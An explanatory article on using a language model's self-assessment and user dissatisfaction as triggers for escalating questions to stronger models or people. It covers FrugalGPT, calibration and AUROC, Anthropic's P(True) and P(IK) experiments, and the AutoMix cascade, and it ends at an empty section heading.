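# Can a language model tell when its own answer is not good enough? Self-assessment and user dissatisfaction as triggers for escalation

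## How a model's judgement of its own answer can trigger escalation

Companies that run large language models charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared twelve commercial models and found that, in March 2023, the same amount of input cost 150 times as much with OpenAI's GPT-4 as with the small model GPT-J. Small models answer many questions as well as large ones do, so an operator who sends every question to the strongest model overpays. But some users would get bad answers if the cheapest model handled everything.

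One option is a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and the system, if it rejects that answer, calls a more expensive model. Passing a question on to a stronger model or to a person is called escalation. The hard part is the trigger, the signal and cut-off that decide whether to escalate. The signal can come from the model's judgement of its own answer, called self-assessment, from an outside judge, or from a user who seems unhappy with the answer.

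### One question through a cascade

One of the tasks in *FrugalGPT* was to read a news headline about gold and output the direction of the price. GPT-J answers first, and a separate scoring program gives the headline and answer together a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.96, the system returns GPT-J's answer. Otherwise, a second inexpensive model, J1-Large, answers, and the system returns that answer if it scores above 0.37. If it doesn't, GPT-4 answers, and the system returns whatever it produces because there is no stronger model to call. For the headline "Gold off the lows after dismal U.S. GDP data", the cascade correctly returned "down", while GPT-4 on its own got it wrong.

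An optimiser chose the two thresholds together, from labelled examples, under a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost. They are far apart, presumably because a rejection at the first stage leads to a call to J1-Large, while a rejection at the second leads to a call to GPT-4, which costs more.

On the headlines, this cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. A cascade can be more accurate than its strongest model because models fail on different questions. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheaper model was right. The paper's best-known figure, a 98% saving, comes from the same dataset, with a cascade tuned only to match GPT-4's accuracy. The savings were 73% on legal sentences and 59% on reading comprehension. These results are based on 2023 models and prices, and the scorer had trained on examples much like the test questions, so 98% is probably a favourable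 case.

A router, by contrast, chooses a model based on the question, usually before any answer exists. This avoids a wasted first call on questions that are plainly too hard for the small model, but the router cannot use the answer itself. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey both designs in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* and note that working systems often combine routing with cascading. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) explain in *CALIBER* that before answering, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, averaged over all the answers it might give, whereas afterwards it can estimate whether its particular answer is right. A model that solves a problem half the time should give 50% before it starts, and something much higher or lower once it has a worked solution to inspect.

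The probe described in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) falls between self-assessment and routing. It is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity after the model has taken in the question. Its signal comes from inside the model, as in self-assessment, but it is read before the model writes anything, as in routing. When the probe triggered escalation, a pair of models matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy on a mathematics test at 17% lower cost.

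### Where the score comes from

The self-assessment that takes the least computation uses probabilities the model already calculates while writing its answer. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probabilities of the tokens it produced can serve as a score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes their geometric mean, so that a long answer does not score lower merely for being long. The score measures how likely the wording was, so a true statement can score low because it could be worded in many ways. Most deployed models also do not expose these probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out.

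To compute P(True), the system shows the model the original question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability that the next token is "True" as the score. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a yes/no version and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The method goes back to Anthropic's 2022 experiments on whether models can judge if their own answers are right.

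Stated confidence needs no access to probabilities, because the prompt simply asks the model to write down how sure it is, say from 0 to 100. But the numbers cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three models and found that fewer than one in twenty stated confidences fell below 50%. They clustered near the top for wrong answers too. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. Overconfidence was worst on hard questions, which are the ones a cascade most needs to catch.

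Another method measures agreement among repeated samples. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and the score is the share of runs that give the most common answer. If four of five answers match, the score is 0.8. Each extra sample requires another full run, which adds to the cost of a design meant to save money.

*FrugalGPT* uses a separate scorer instead of having the answering model judge its own answer. Chen and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any in the cascade, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer is correct. A separate scorer does not inherit the answering model's overconfidence, but it needs labelled examples that resemble the questions it will later receive. The larger model can also judge the answer. Fanconi and van der Schaar point out that this costs much less than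 having it write a new one, particularly when the answer involves long reasoning.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score, however it is produced, can be good in two separate ways. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score can do well on one measure and poorly on the other, which matters here because an escalation trigger depends on discrimination, while many papers lead with calibration.

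Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to escalate, because any threshold either accepts them all or rejects them all. Model B gives its right answers 95% confidence and its wrong ones 90%. It is badly calibrated, since none of the answers it gives 90% confidence is right, but escalating every answer below 92% would catch all the errors and none of the correct answers.

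| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Confidence when right | 70% | 95% |
| Confidence when wrong | 70% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.305 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.245 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

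ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Model B has 70 answers with a gap of 0.05 and 30 with a gap of 0.90, which gives 0.305. The result depends on the choice of bins, and putting both of Model B's values into a single bin from 90% to 100% would give 0.235.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes that the score combines both qualities. This can make it misleading. Model A has the better score in the table, even though no threshold can turn its confidence into a working trigger.

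AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because only the order of the scores matters, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats AUROC as less useful than calibration in deployment. That is fair when a person reads the confidence score, but AUROC seems more useful when the score triggers escalation. With a modest set of labelled answers, an operator can repair Model B by moving the threshold or by mapping 95% to 100% and 90% to 0%, but neither change can repair Model A.

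Similar patterns occur in real models. When Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for accurate confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Training had changed how often the model gave each of a few favoured confidence values, until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Conversely, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports open models whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well while their ECE stayed high.

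A perfectly calibrated confidence score saves little money if it is the same for every request. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which the small model is right 90% of the time, the large one is right 99% of the time, and the score is always 90%. Because the score doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, the operator has to send about 89% of requests, chosen at random, to the large model to reach 98% accuracy. Although the large model costs 25 times as much as the small one, this reduces the bill by a factor of only 1.12 compared with sending it every request.

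Measured triggers fall between the two invented models. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three models that reason at length before answering. Stated confidence from a single run had an AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in the sciences and 0.69 in the humanities. Adding a second run, and averaging stated confidence with the agreement between the two runs, raised these to 0.84, 0.80 and 0.75.

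Even the ranking of methods can depend on the prompt, so a claim that one signal beats another means little unless it specifies the prompt. Kim and Kang scored the same answers from five open models in several ways and got an average AUROC of 0.70 for stated confidence. For token probability, they got 0.57 when they read it after the bare question and 0.76 when they read it under the prompt that had produced the answer. A live cascade would normally read the probabilities as the model writes the answer, so the higher figure is probably more relevant.

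### The bill, and two kinds of mistake

Every question in a cascade pays for the small model, and a fraction r of them also pays for the large one:

average cost = c_small + r × c_large

Suppose a thousand questions cost $1 with the small model and $25 with the large one. A cascade that escalates 20% of them costs $1 + 0.2 × $25 = $6. If it escalates 96%, it costs $25, the same as using the large model for everything. Above 96%, it costs more, and most users have to wait for two models. In general, the cascade saves money only while the share of accepted answers exceeds the small model's cost divided by the large model's (c_small / c_large). If the large model is only twice as expensive, the cascade stops saving money once half the questions escalate.

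The formula overstates the cascade's savings because it assumes that escalated questions cost the same as the others, whereas hard questions tend to be long. Elbakoury and colleagues give an extreme example for a router: if the 2% of requests that go to the large model use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, a nominal 17-fold saving falls to less than 1.5-fold.

The cost formula is silent about whether the trigger picked the right questions. It can go wrong by letting a bad answer through or by escalating a good one. Suppose the small model gets 700 of the thousand questions right, and a threshold sorts them like this:

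| | Answer returned | Question escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right (700) | 600 | 100 (needless escalation) |
| Small model wrong (300) | 60 (missed bad answer) | 240 |

The cascade costs $1 + 0.34 × $25 = $9.50. Suppose the large model would correct 80% of the small model's errors and fail on 5% of the questions the small model gets right. The cascade then gives 600 + 95 + 192 = 887 correct answers, while the large model alone would give 905 for $25. Escalating 340 questions at random would also cost $9.50 but give only about 770 correct answers, so the trigger adds about 117. Needless escalation also turns five correct answers into wrong ones.

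That is a rather good trigger, since a score that only sorted answers into these two groups would have an AUROC of 0.83. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) found values between 0.63 and 0.80 for confidence scores in two-model cascades across five benchmarks. The cascades still beat the best single model available for the same money by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. However, AUROC alone does not show whether escalation will help, because a low score may mark a question that is hard for every model, in which case the larger model will get it wrong too. Researchers at Cisco have tested directly whether a model's doubt predicts that a larger model will help.

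Raising the threshold catches more bad answers but also escalates more good ones. The right threshold depends on how serious each mistake is. Moslem and Kelleher stress that the two are not equally serious, because a needless escalation wastes money and time, while a missed bad answer reaches the user. Chen and colleagues show a harmless example of needless escalation, in which all three models gave the same answer but the early scores were too low to stop the cascade. Missed bad answers are harder to notice. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a system that extracts a date, an account number and a total from an invoice, and accepts the result if all three are present and in the proper format, so it always accepts a wrong account number that is in the proper format.

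Calibration makes it easier to choose the threshold for escalation. The small model's call has already been paid for, so escalation makes sense when the expected gain is worth more than the large model's call costs. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents, the large model's call costs 2.5 cents, and the large model is right 90% of the time on questions of this sort. Escalation is then worthwhile whenever the first answer has less than a 65% chance of being right. If the scores are calibrated, the operator can set the threshold at 65%. With Model B's raw scores, that threshold would never trigger escalation, because the lowest score is 90%. Those scores still contain the information needed, but someone has to check labelled answers first to find that the threshold should be 92%.

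### What counts as an adequate answer

So far "good enough" has meant "correct", as it does in most of the experimental literature. Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that each response is either correct or incorrect, with no ambiguity. Bouchard describes right-or-wrong scoring as a limitation. Correctness is a reasonable place to start because trivia questions and mathematics problems have answer keys, so thousands of them can be marked automatically.

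A correct answer may still not give the user what they need. When someone whose flight was cancelled asks how to get a refund, the reply may state the rules correctly but leave out the deadline for claiming. Or it may explain cash refunds accurately and completely when the person wanted a seat on the next plane. A scorer trained on correctness is not designed to catch either problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that labelling free-form text as correct or incorrect loses much of what matters in open-ended answers, and that both correctness and confidence are hard to define when many answers are valid. Some routers instead learn from records of which of two answers people preferred. This gets closer to what users want, though people can prefer a wrong answer.

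Users also provide evidence that a model's self-assessment doesn't contain. Repeating the question, correcting the reply or complaining is a sign that the answer failed, even if it was true. Researchers call such evidence implicit feedback when it comes from what users do or write next rather than from a rating they are asked for. Moslem and Kelleher describe a system by Bae and colleagues that treats a resubmitted question as a sign of dissatisfaction and learns from it which model to use.

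User dissatisfaction can trigger escalation only after the user has read a bad answer, and perhaps acted on it, whereas self-assessment can stop the answer before anyone sees it. Dissatisfaction also misses some bad answers, because some users leave without complaining, and a person who asked because they did not know the answer may be content with a wrong one. Since the two signals fail in different cases, combining them is an obvious idea, but Moslem and Kelleher found no method in their survey that both used signals from the response and kept adapting from feedback once in use.

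## Anthropic's 2022 experiments on whether models know their answers are right

Researchers at Anthropic introduced P(True), the score a model gives its own proposed answer, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, July 2022). They were interested in honesty rather than cost. An honest system has to know how far to trust its own claims, so they tested whether a language model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They did not build a cascade, but a cascade could escalate any answer that the model marks as false.

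Anthropic tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nearly all the experiments used models that had only learned to continue text, without the later chat training that can worsen calibration. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), Lambada (filling in a missing word in a passage), simple arithmetic, GSM8k (school maths word problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs). A program can mark the answers to all of these. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the patterns in the results matter more now than the scores.

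### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter and the model only had to pick one, the largest models' probabilities for their answers matched their accuracy well. This method doesn't work for open questions, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

Next they replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether a model could reject every specific answer. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. This is discouraging for escalation, because a trigger has to reject a bad answer without having a better one available.

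The model was again well calibrated when it judged one answer at a time as true or false, and the experiments used this method for open questions. First the model receives a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and writes an answer, sampling each token from its own probabilities. A second prompt repeats the question, gives that answer under the label "Proposed Answer", and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The prompt ends with "The proposed answer is:", and P(True) is the probability the model then assigns to "(A)". The model doesn't write an explanation, so the check takes little more compute than reading the second prompt.

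### Right answers, wrong answers and the cut-off

The 52-billion-parameter model assigned noticeably higher P(True) to right answers than to wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues then kept only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. These were right substantially more often than the full set, and the gap grew with model size. The researchers concluded that as models improve, their ability to check answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

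The paper shows these results as charts, but *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for using P(True) to judge answers to MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The AUROC was 0.81 for answers from the chat model Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. These AUROCs are close to those Bouchard found for confidence scores in two-model cascades. The ECE was poor, at about 0.2 for both models.

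The number of questions a cascade would escalate depended heavily on the prompt, and it can't be inferred from the higher accuracy among the kept answers. The first and simplest prompt contained six worked examples that the researchers wrote, each with a question, an answer and the correct verdict. With it, the 52-billion-parameter model separated right from wrong answers, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5, so a cascade with its threshold there would have escalated almost none of them.

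Calibration improved greatly when the prompt instead held 20 examples from the same task as the question, but AUROC improved less. An operator could get much the same benefit without lengthening every prompt by using a small set of marked answers to adjust the threshold. On programs and word problems, the answers selected with the six fixed examples seem to have been better than those selected with the 20, possibly because answers to these tasks are long.

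The paper's Brier scores can also be misleading. The smallest models got nearly all the programs wrong, so they could get an excellent Brier score by assigning every answer a P(True) near zero. This would not help a cascade, because the small model would have almost no right answers to keep.

### Showing the model its other attempts

Self-assessment improved when the model could compare an answer with others it might have given. The researchers had the model answer each question five times, listed all five answers in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked whether a particular one was true. The paper's example asks who the third president of the United States was. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge "James Monroe".

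Showing the model a list of sampled answers helped significantly on trivia, missing words and arithmetic, and less on programs and word problems. Combining the list with 20 worked examples gave the best Brier score on every task. The method resembles the agreement score from the previous section, except that the model evaluates the alternatives itself, so it can still rate an answer highest even if that answer appears only once.

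This improvement requires extra attempts, which add to the cost of every question, including the easy ones. If the large model costs 25 times as much as the small one, five answers from the small model cost a fifth as much as one from the large model. That expense is reasonable for short trivia answers but not for programs and worked solutions, which cost more to generate and are the tasks where the extra attempts helped least.

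Kadavath and colleagues also measured how much a model's answers varied, without asking the model to judge them. They sampled 200 answers per question and calculated their entropy, which is higher when the answers are more varied. On trivia, high entropy suggested that the model didn't know the answer. On HumanEval, entropy became a worse signal as the models got larger, because a capable model can write many different programs that all work. Varied answers are therefore a risky trigger for escalation on any task with many good answers, which includes most of what people ask a chat assistant to write.

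### Why a model's own errors are hard to catch

P(True) was harder to get right than the earlier true-or-false questions. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the wrong answers a model writes are necessarily plausible to it, while wrong options written by someone else may be much easier to dismiss. They tested this by having models of each size judge answers from models of other sizes. Smaller models' answers were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judge. Larger judges did better, even on their own answers.

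The result of this experiment could come from models accepting their own answers too readily, or from small models making cruder mistakes that any judge can spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these two causes, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged the wrong answers of all six, and the analysis controlled for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six judges were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models.

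The problem extends to similar models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), the more a judge's own solutions resembled another model's, the more likely it was to accept that model's wrong solutions. It is natural to build a cascade in which a large model checks a smaller one from the same family, but that check may be less independent than the difference in size suggests.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found exceptions, though, when it tested how well GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 find errors in solutions to difficult maths problems. Gemini and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions. All three models found errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, while Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions. This fits the pattern in Anthropic's 2022 experiments. A cascade that relies on self-assessment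 has its weakest model check the answers that model is most likely to accept. Where the budget allows, a stronger model from another family seems a better checker.

Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that their models had no way to distinguish their own text from text supplied by someone else. P(True) is therefore a judgement about a claim that happens to be the model's own, and making it requires no self-knowledge. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some newer models can partly tell the difference.

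### P(IK): predicting success before answering

In the second half of the 2022 paper, Kadavath and colleagues test whether a model can predict its own success from the question alone. They call the predicted probability of a correct answer P(IK), for "I know". P(IK) suits a router, which has no answer to inspect when it chooses a model.

Unlike P(True), P(IK) requires training. The researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 copies labeled "I don't know" to the training data, so the target probability was in effect two thirds. They then added a small extra output, called a value head, to the model and trained the two together to predict these labels. They also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gain in early experiments.

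The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model. The first two columns of numbers are for the version trained only on trivia, and the last two are for the version trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8k. A question counts as known if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts.

| Task | AUROC (trivia only) | Brier score (trivia only) | AUROC (four tasks) | Brier score (four tasks) |
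|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Lambada (missing words) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k (word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Ranking can carry over to a new task even when calibration does not, and arithmetic is the clearest example. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.93. But its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic, because the probabilities were at the wrong level. On Lambada, the ranking was only a little better than chance, and the model gave low scores to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. A router that kept its threshold from trivia would probably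 have sent almost all the Lambada questions to the larger model, including the many that the small one could answer.

A likely reason is that some signs of difficulty are common to many tasks, whereas a model trained only on trivia has no evidence of how often it succeeds at filling in missing words. Training on more tasks helped, but on GSM8k the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. An operator who adds a new kind of request to a router should therefore expect to set the threshold again.

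Later work is mixed on how well such predictions generalize to new tasks. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, doubted that a trained value head would work well across different tasks. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded after the model had read the question but before it answered. Classifiers trained on trivia also predicted whether the models would answer other sets of knowledge questions correctly, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

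Correctness is harder to predict from the question alone when a model reasons at length before answering. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a simple classifier of this kind had an AUROC of only 0.64 for the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, and a more flexible one reached 0.76. This is probably because much of the outcome depends on reasoning the model has not yet done.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the researchers had trained it only on bare questions. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the score was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. This suits a router, because a small model with the right document may not need help. Hints for word problems had a similar effect. Longer hints generally raised the score more, and irrelevant ones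 lowered it. Hints with faulty working got lower scores than good ones but could still raise the score, so a bad document could keep a question with the small model when the router ought to escalate it.

### Self-knowledge or just difficulty

A high P(IK) could mean that the model recognises something it has learned, or only that the question looks easy. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models of identical design. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality collection of text, and model B on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The models mostly got the same trivia questions right, so the researchers looked at the questions that only one model answered correctly. There were 650 of these for model A and 826 for model B.

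| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it could answer than to those only the other model could answer, which suggests that P(IK) measures more than general difficulty. But the differences were only about six percentage points, so a trigger that relied on them would make many mistakes.

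In a second test, the researchers trained each model to predict both its own successes and the other's. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. Both models scored 0.863 on model A's successes, so the 2022 experiments gave only weak evidence of self-knowledge.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a modern version of this test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to predict a model's success from its own internal activity or from that of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, a model's own activity did not consistently give better predictions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so predicting one model's success largely predicted the other's.

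When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the models differed, a model's own activity predicted whether its factual answers were right better than another model's activity did. The advantage was small, mostly between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC in a version that added a 32-billion-parameter model. There was no advantage in maths. Their explanation is that factual success depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem lies in the problem itself, so any model can detect it.

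Two other results also suggest that most of the signal is shared between models. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, a model from another company, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) estimates that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in models' results on capability questions is specific to one model, although the figure depends on which models are compared.

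A score that tracks general difficulty is less likely to trigger escalation when the small model hasn't learned an ordinary fact, even though a larger model may well answer correctly.

If most of the signal is shared between models, another model can judge the answer. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of which answers eight different models got right and wrong. On two sets of MMLU answers where P(True) had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71, this judge reached 0.89 and 0.87, with an ECE below 0.03. Training it requires thousands of marked answers, and it generalized less well to new question sets than to new models. An operator who has such records will probably get a better trigger by training a judge on them than by asking the small model whether it was right.

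## AutoMix, where a small model checks its answer before a larger one is called

Many operators have no such records. They may also have access only to a model's text output, so they cannot read P(True) from token probabilities. *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023; published at NeurIPS 2024) describes a cascade designed for this situation. It was an early system to use a small model's check of its own answer as the trigger for calling a larger model. It needs no trained judge and can work with as few as 50 marked questions.

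### From verdicts to a score

Each task consists of a text, such as a story, a research paper or a conversation, and a question about it. The small model answers the question. The system then gives the same model the text, the question and the answer, and prompts it to judge whether the answer is correct according to the text. The model writes a short reason and a verdict, "Correct" or "Incorrect". The prompt includes the same few worked examples for every task. In one, the Pink Moon occurs in April according to the text, the proposed answer is July, and the verdict is "Incorrect".

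The system runs this check eight times with some randomness in the output, and the score v is the share of "Correct" verdicts, so six out of eight gives 0.75. Unlike the agreement method described earlier, which samples new answers, AutoMix samples several verdicts on one answer.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 13B was given a passage about the history of tea and asked when Shen Nong drank tea. It answered "He took it in 1990", although the passage gives the date as about 2737 BC. When the same model checked this answer against the passage, it wrote that the passage does not mention 1990 and rejected the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that comparing a definite claim with the text can expose a contradiction that was not evident during the first attempt.

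The AutoMix paper counts the eight checks as one call because, on two of its datasets, the text the model reads is 50 to 60 times as long as what it writes. This assumes that the provider charges for reading the text once, not eight times. Every question then costs two small-model calls before any escalation, so the share of accepted answers needed to save money doubles to 2 × c_small / c_large. That is 2% if the large model costs 100 times as much as the small one, and 20% if it costs ten times as much.

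### Acting on an unreliable score

The check makes mistakes. In another example, a news story describes a boy with severe burns, and the question is how long he will take to recover. The small model answered that he never would. The reference answer was that his recovery would be lifelong, which means much the same, but the check rejected the small model's answer.

For Llama 2 13B, answers with higher scores were generally right more often, but on two of the five datasets accuracy did not always rise with the score. The standard for "right" was also lenient, since an answer only needed an F1 above 0.1, where F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

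Even a perfect check would concern only the small model's answer, and the larger model may not be able to answer the question either.

Aggarwal and colleagues therefore tried two ways of using the score. One is an ordinary threshold. The other is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for choosing actions when the facts that matter are hidden and the evidence about them is unreliable. In AutoMix, the hidden facts are how well each model would do on the question at hand. The router observes only v, and it can keep the current answer or call a larger model. It tries to maximise

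reward = performance − λ × cost

where λ expresses how much performance the operator would give up to save one unit of cost.

The router starts by assigning equal probability to every possible state of the hidden facts. After it observes v, it multiplies each state's probability by the probability of seeing v in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With two models, the router then escalates if the expected gain in performance from the large model is greater than λ × c_large.

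The router estimates the probabilities of each score from marked training questions that both models have answered and the small model has checked. With fifty questions, there are only a handful for each of the nine possible scores, so the router smooths the data by also counting each example, with less weight, towards similar scores and states. AutoMix needs no other training. The system can work out all its decisions in advance and store them in a table, so the router takes less than a millisecond per question.

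### One score, two decisions

Suppose an operator can pair a small model with either of two larger ones, A or B. On one question, two of the eight checks come back "Correct". Each question has four possible states, depending on which models can answer it, and the router starts by giving each state a probability of 25%. The numbers below are invented.

| Who gets the question right | Chance of this score (pair A) | Belief afterwards (pair A) | Chance of this score (pair B) | Belief afterwards (pair B) |
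|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 5% | 12.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Only the small model | 5% | 12.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Only the large model | 20% | 50% | 6% | 15% |
| Neither | 10% | 25% | 24% | 60% |

In both pairs, the small model's answer has a 25% chance of being right. Large model A has a 62.5% chance and large model B only 27.5%. If a right answer is worth 10 cents and a large-model call costs 2.5 cents, escalation has to raise the chance of a right answer by at least 25 percentage points. Model A raises it by 37.5 points, so the router escalates. Model B raises it by 2.5 points, so the router keeps the small model's answer, even though that answer is probably wrong.

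The operator could also set a separate threshold for each pair, but a threshold always escalates the questions with the lowest scores first. The POMDP router can escalate questions with middling scores and keep the small model's answers to those with the lowest. It did this on questions about research papers with Mistral 7B as the small model, because GPT-4 tended to fail on the low-scoring questions too. This saves money, but the user receives an answer that there is good reason to doubt. AutoMix cannot decline to answer or ask a person.

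### What AutoMix saved

Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B as small models and GPT-4 as the large one. In separate tests, they used Llama 2 70B as a middle tier. GPT-4 cost 60 to 200 times as much as the small models. The datasets were QASPER (questions about research papers), QuALITY (long articles and stories), CoQA (conversations about a passage), MuTual (choosing the next reply in a dialogue) and DIPLOMAT (implied meaning in dialogue).

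The paper measures how much performance each extra unit of spending buys:

benefit per cost = (P_cascade − P_small) / (C_cascade − C_small)

It compares this with the benefit per cost of always using the large model. If the small model scores 60% for $1 and the large one scores 80% for $101, each extra dollar buys 0.2 percentage points. A cascade that scores 75% for $51 buys 0.3 points per extra dollar, a gain of 50%. Sending questions to the large model at random gives no gain. The table shows the percentage gains with the POMDP router.

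| Small model | DIPLOMAT | MuTual | CoQA | QASPER | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 156.8 | 46.7 | 12.4 | 69.3 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58.5 | 12.4 | 83.1 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 151.2 | 18.8 | 65.0 | 114.7 | 24.1 |

AutoMix's fifteen gains are all positive and average 59%. On the same tests, FrugalGPT's trained scorer averages 14% and HybridLLM, a trained router, averages 11%. The comparison favoured both by treating their scoring as free.

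However, AutoMix with an ordinary threshold averages 57%, so the POMDP adds little when there are only two models, and most of the gain comes from the repeated check. An operator with two models could reasonably begin with a threshold. The POMDP seems more useful with three models. In one test, the middle model was worse than the small one, and the router learned to skip it, while FrugalGPT kept calling it.

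AutoMix also needs little training data. With 50 training examples it kept a gain of 15% and was more than 20 points ahead of both rivals, though FrugalGPT narrowed the gap as the training set grew. The router worked on new tasks too. Trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, it had average gains of 28% to 71%, depending on the small model.

According to the paper's abstract, AutoMix cuts computational cost by over 50% for comparable performance. The introduction presents this as a saving over earlier routing methods, but no table breaks the figure down. The measured gains over random mixing suggest a smaller typical saving. A gain of 59% means the same performance with about 37% less extra spending. Halving the extra spending would take a gain of 100%, which only three of the fifteen combinations reach.

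All of these tasks come with a text to check the answer against. Aggarwal and colleagues say they designed AutoMix for such tasks, not for common-sense reasoning or factual questions without a source. A customer-service assistant that answers from a company's help pages would fit the design well. But the check only tests whether the text supports the answer, so it would pass an answer copied accurately from an outdated page.

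### Why the same check can fail at repair

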